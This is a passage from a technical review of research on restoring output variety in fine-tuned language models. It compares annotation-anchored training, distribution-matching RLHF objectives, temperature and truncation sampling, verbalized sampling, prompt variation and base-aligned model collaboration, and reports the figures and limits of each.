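Fine-tuning should improve $Q$, the way the model turns an idea into a good answer. But ordinary fine-tuning also replaces $R$, the range of ideas the model learned from the web, with the narrower range in the fine-tuning examples.

To keep the two apart, the researchers had a language model label passages of the original training text with tags for things like topic, place and characters. They trained their own models to predict the tags and then the text. During fine-tuning, each example contained a request, tags and a response, but training corrected only errors in the response. The models therefore learned how to answer without learning which ideas were most common in the examples. A finished model writes tags first and then a response to fit them. For one story, it wrote tags for Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein.

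Springer and colleagues asked models for stories and measured the entropy of features such as the setting and the main character's name. For their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 in the base version, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which therefore recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in ordinary fine-tuning. It recovered less in smaller models, about 56% at 1 billion parameters. Average accuracy on standard tests was almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, 62.3% against 62.4%. The stories were rough, as one might expect from such small models. For example, the Baghdad story introduced a young woman called Amira, then gave its characters' names as Mir Hussein and Abbey.

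In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether narrow examples cause a loss of variety. They fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote stories on fewer topics. With the tags, the range of topics depended much less on the examples. This is strong evidence that narrow examples do cause the loss, since the researchers changed little else.

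The method's main drawback is that the tags have to be added when the base model is trained. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, variety was close to that after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the benefit also disappeared when the model wrote without the tags. The trial stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show whether the recovered variety would remain after RLHF.

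### Training towards a chosen level or mix

A developer may want a particular amount of variety rather than as much as possible. In a September 2026 study, Skobelev and colleagues aimed to match the variety of human answers and found that ordinary fine-tuning on enough of those answers did so without a special training objective. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

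The improvement on surveys also held for respondents whose answers the researchers had kept out of training. To compare programs, the researchers represented each one as a tree of its parts and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. By this measure, the models' programs were between 0.74 and 1.64 times as similar to one another as human programs were before fine-tuning, which brought all four models closer to the human level.

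Their trials with artificial languages help explain why more data works. The researchers trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes to separate the sources of the gap. Even when a model started out favouring common tokens, most of the excess sameness came from variation between runs and from squared error, both of which tend to shrink as the sample grows.

If the target measures only variety, a model can meet it without giving each answer as often as people do. For example, if 60% of people answer yes and a model answers yes 40% of the time, the model has exactly the human level of variety but the wrong majority. The method also needs many human answers that represent the intended population, which are feasible to collect for surveys but difficult for advice or stories.

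Dierking and colleagues let the developer set the mix of views directly. Their objective subtracts a second penalty from the usual one for RLHF:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

Here $q$ is the target share for each view, $p_\pi$ is the share that the policy actually gives it, and γ is the weight of the new penalty. The researchers proved that the best policy changes only how often each view appears. Among responses that express the same view, the ratios stay as they would be under ordinary RLHF. The share of each view $s$ becomes

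$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; q(s)^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Suppose ordinary RLHF would make a model recommend the planned trip 98% of the time and the spontaneous one 2%, and the developer wants an even split. If γ equals β, the split is 87.5% to 12.5%. If γ is nine times β, it is about 60% to 40%. As β approaches zero, the less rewarded recommendation would vanish under ordinary RLHF, but here it keeps some share, though that share can be tiny if the reward gap is large compared with γ.

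*Stance-distribution matching* uses one language model to decide which prompts raise the issue and another to rate where each response stands on it. It pools these ratings over all the relevant prompts instead of checking each prompt separately. A model could therefore meet a target of an even split by always recommending a plan for trips to Italy and always recommending spontaneity for trips to Spain. Users would see both views across different questions, but anyone who repeated a question would get the same answer. Dierking and colleagues argue that the mix across questions is what matters when people use a model.

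In a small trial, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two settings, with a reward model that favoured one side of one cultural value and a target set for a different value. The model moved to the rewarded side of the first value and closer to the target on the second. The trial does not show what happens when the reward directly opposes the target, or whether the model remains easier to steer towards other views.

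### Where researchers have tried each remedy

Few of these trials tested RLHF as companies practise it. MARA's chat trial and MODA used reward models trained on preference comparisons. The MODA team also ran DARLING and Diverse Preference Optimization on open-ended requests, where answers cannot be checked automatically. The reward model for stance-distribution matching favoured a side the researchers had picked. Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO only on grids, puzzles and molecules, while the trials of DPH-RL and DMPO covered database queries, maths and optimisation problems. The two methods based on supervised fine-tuning used no reward.

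| Method | Cause addressed | Setting tested | Gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | Objective favours likely or slightly better answers | Choice of two numbers, chat with a preference reward, molecules | Near-even choice of numbers; small gain in chat | Ignores differences among good answers |
| IPS-GRPO | Common answers collect more credit | Grids, puzzles, molecules | About three to six times as many valid puzzle answers as GRPO | Must identify matching answers; sensitive to group size |
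| Entropy bonus | Policy becomes too certain | Preference training, grids, supportive conversation | Mixed | Can reward new wording alone |
| DPH-RL | Forgetting of earlier solutions | Database queries, maths | Keeps more skills outside the training data | More rehearsal can lower accuracy |
| DMPO | First successful answer takes over | Optimisation problems, maths | Better solutions than GRPO | Variety not measured directly |
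| Diverse Preference Optimization | Preference pairs ignore variety | Open-ended requests | Embedding distance doubled | Strange failures may go unpunished |
| DARLING | Reward ignores variety | Maths, open-ended requests | More problems solved, especially over many attempts | Novelty can offset mediocre quality |
| MODA | Reward ignores variety | Open-ended requests with a preference reward | Largest gain on requests without written reasoning | Lower answer quality in some settings |
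| Annotation-anchored training | Narrow fine-tuning examples | Stories and chat, small models | About 85% of lost story variety recovered at the largest size | Needs a specially trained base model |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Model has not learned the human range | Surveys, programs | Survey variety within 10% of the human level | Needs thousands of representative answers |
| Stance-distribution matching | Reward favours one view | Cultural values, constructed reward | Mix of views closer to the target | Relies on model judges; only a preliminary trial |

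## Trials of changed prompting and sampling

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change the prompt and, with some models, how the program samples tokens from the model's probabilities. Neither change alters the trained model, so if either restores variety, training cannot have erased it completely.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the best-known setting for variety. Before each draw, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

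$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, sampling at a temperature of 2 takes the square roots of those probabilities, 0.995 and 0.1, and rescales them to about 91% and 9%. The first answer is still far more common, and no finite temperature makes the two equal.

The gap can be far wider than this. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to pick between options in stated proportions, such as 70% to 30%. For some requests, the logits of its top two options differed by more than 14, which makes the first over a million times as likely as the second. At a temperature of 2, the first would still be about 1,100 times as likely. A 70–30 split would need a temperature near 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

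Higher temperatures also make nonsense more likely. Suppose that in the two-answer example, 20,000 unsuitable tokens share one millionth of the probability. At a temperature of 2, their combined share rises to about 11%, more than the second answer's 8%. If every position in a text were like this, only about 9% of 20-token runs would be free of unsuitable tokens. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) show that a simplified model's coverage of acceptable texts can rise with temperature at first, but falls once unacceptable tokens take up too much of the output.

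In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose at higher temperatures on school maths problems and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose worked answers are about twice as long. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of 13 open-weight models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the others lost at most 10. Only two models lost heavily on the shorter maths answers. The six models lost points because more of their replies ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers.

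Developers can prevent much of this damage by *truncation*, which means discarding the least likely tokens before each draw. One method, min-p, typically keeps only tokens that are at least 5% as likely as the top one. In the example, min-p would remove all the nonsense if applied after the temperature change, and would leave the two good answers at 91% and 9%. In the four fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, the best method restored accuracy at temperature 1.3 to within six points of accuracy at 0.7.

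Raising the temperature makes answers more varied when a model's probabilities are less lopsided. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, higher temperatures greatly reduced the number of questions on which a model always gave the same answer, though more of its answers were invalid. The benefits were smaller in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), where higher temperatures changed the effective number of response categories by less than 0.5 for most models, and most became incoherent at 2.0.

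Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, may add variety without reproducing the variety of real text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text, but at that setting more of its output fell outside the range of the real text. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models do not let users set the temperature.

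### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for mode collapse, propose changing the request instead. Their method, *verbalized sampling*, has three steps:

1. The user asks for several responses and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities.
2. The model writes the responses and a number beside each one.
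3. The user keeps the whole list, or a program picks one response, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

In the paper's example, the model answered five ordinary requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about a mugging. When asked once for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different jokes, including "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself". The stated probabilities ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. The model writes these numbers as part of its answer, so they need not match the probabilities used to sample its tokens.

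The method works because the most likely answer changes with the request. If a policy tells the mugging joke 95% of the time, five separate requests will all produce that joke 77% of the time. But five copies would be a strange reply to a single request for five jokes, so even a policy that nearly always gives its most likely reply will write a varied list. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities does more than asking for a list. In their analysis, the most likely list treats its items as equally common, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution approximates the range of responses the model learned before tuning.

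The models tested included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model wrote 30 responses per prompt, in groups of five when asked for several at once. The table shows embedding distance averaged over the models, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
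| Five with probabilities, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary requests and, in one comparison, recovered 66.8% of a base model's diversity. Diversity increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Users could also ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.01, and lower thresholds gave more varied text. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. The simplest version lowered writing quality, especially in smaller models, but larger models wrote better when they reasoned first.

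### Whether a plain list does as well

In the table, asking for a plain list without probabilities accounts for 59% to 89% of the improvement from one response to five with probabilities. Human raters also scored pairs of responses for variety on a scale of 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, so the probabilities added almost nothing. The probabilities mattered more for stories, where the averages were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06.

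An independent test found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, measured the total quality of a model's distinct answers as a share of the highest possible total. Across 200 answers to open-ended prompts, GPT-4o scored 24.8% when asked to list all the answers it could and 19.6% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 26.1% and 23.8%, respectively. With the original instructions for verbalized sampling, GPT-4o scored 17.5%, compared with 16.9% for a matching prompt without probabilities. The wording and placement of the instructions therefore mattered more than the request for probabilities.

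Listing answers also lowers their quality. For a model picked at random from the 18 that Liu and colleagues studied, listing raised the average number of different answers out of 50 from 13.7 to 27.8 but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7. On a second set of prompts, listed answers were about two thirds shorter, and those later in a list tended to be worse.

The same difficulty arose with stories in *GENIE* (2026), which compared four ways of making them more novel. Verbalized sampling seemed to work best, with clear gains in five of six features, including plot and setting, but its stories averaged 98 words, compared with about 500 for ordinary ones. Putting an earlier story in the prompt, so that the model could depart from it, improved the same five features by similar or smaller amounts and kept the stories at full length.

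These results support asking a model for several answers at once, but they don't show that it must also state probabilities. How much the newest models would gain is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models benefited more, but that trend may not have continued in models released since.

### Varying the context

One way to avoid short answers is to choose an idea before writing the full response. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) had models produce a range of outlines or keywords, then write a separate response from each. On DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-Large-3, the responses varied more in meaning and structure than those from simpler methods, and their quality was similar. Responses written from different outlines differed more than responses written from the same one, so most of the added variety came from the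 outlines.

Changing the language a model reasons in can also make its answers more varied. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models that reasoned in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave answers about as varied as models that reasoned in English at 2.0.

Personas are a less reliable source of varied answers. Researchers who simulate surveys often describe a different person in each prompt and add up the answers. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using 100 personas and 100 questions from US opinion surveys. Of the persona-question pairs they tested repeatedly, 57% produced the same answer all 50 times. A real person might also answer consistently, so this alone is not a fault. But about 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change for the totals to match the real survey results, and personas copied from actual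 respondents did no better.

When they skipped the personas and asked GPT-4o for the whole distribution of answers, the error fell to 22%. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than their tests with stated proportions, where the model described a 70–30 split correctly but picked the same option in all 200 draws. The model could have copied that description from the prompt. In those tests, too, a list of examples worked as well as stated probabilities.

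Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the error from 46% to 36%, whereas changes to spacing and punctuation had no effect. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, which suggests that reordering did more than scatter the answers at random.

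More varied answers are not always more accurate, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) does not treat methods for restoring diversity as a substitute for training a model to match stated proportions.

### Borrowing words from the base model

If a tuned model has lost variety that its base model still has, a program can use both models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3. Out of ten answers to a request, the base version gave 8.1 different ones with an average quality score of 1.3, while the tuned version gave 2.6 with an average score of 7.6.

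BACo switches between the base model and the tuned model while writing a single response. Under its best rule, the tuned model writes the next token if its most likely choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes the token when its most likely choice has a probability below a set threshold, since several continuations are then plausible. When the base model is more certain, the tuned model writes the token. For example, the base model might choose the destination in a travel suggestion while the tuned model keeps the sentence coherent. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text.

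BACo improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the best competing method that needed no retraining. Switching between models at random scored nearly as well overall, but mostly varied the wording. When Wang and colleagues paired two tuned Llama models instead, they gained almost nothing, which suggests that the variety came from the base model.

Four annotators found BACo's answers more varied than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench prompts and 64% on WildChat requests. They also rated BACo's answers higher for quality on both sets. But the tuned model's automatic quality score in this comparison was 5.9, well below the 7.6 in the team's first test, so the annotators may have judged weaker answers than the tuned model can produce.

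The method needs access to both models, which rules out most commercial assistants. At high thresholds, responses tended to end too early. The base model has had no safety training, and greater diversity could bring more harmful text, so the researchers recommend ordinary content filters.

### What remains in the trained model

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. The change they tested was making the Olmo 3 Think models skip their written reasoning. They did not change the requests, each of which still asked for one response at a time, so their finding does not necessarily contradict the results for lists and verbalized sampling.

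That test does not show what the same models would do if asked for five answers or a distribution of answers. A different request produces a different probability distribution, which can be varied even if the one for the original request is not. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling increased variety after each of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and training with verifiable rewards. Tuned models can therefore still produce answers that they rarely give by default.

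It is less clear how many alternatives survive training. A model that reaches two thirds of its base model's diversity has not fully recovered it, and even equal diversity scores would not prove that the two models produced the same ideas. Some losses, such as the loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues observed, are also hard to reverse by prompting.
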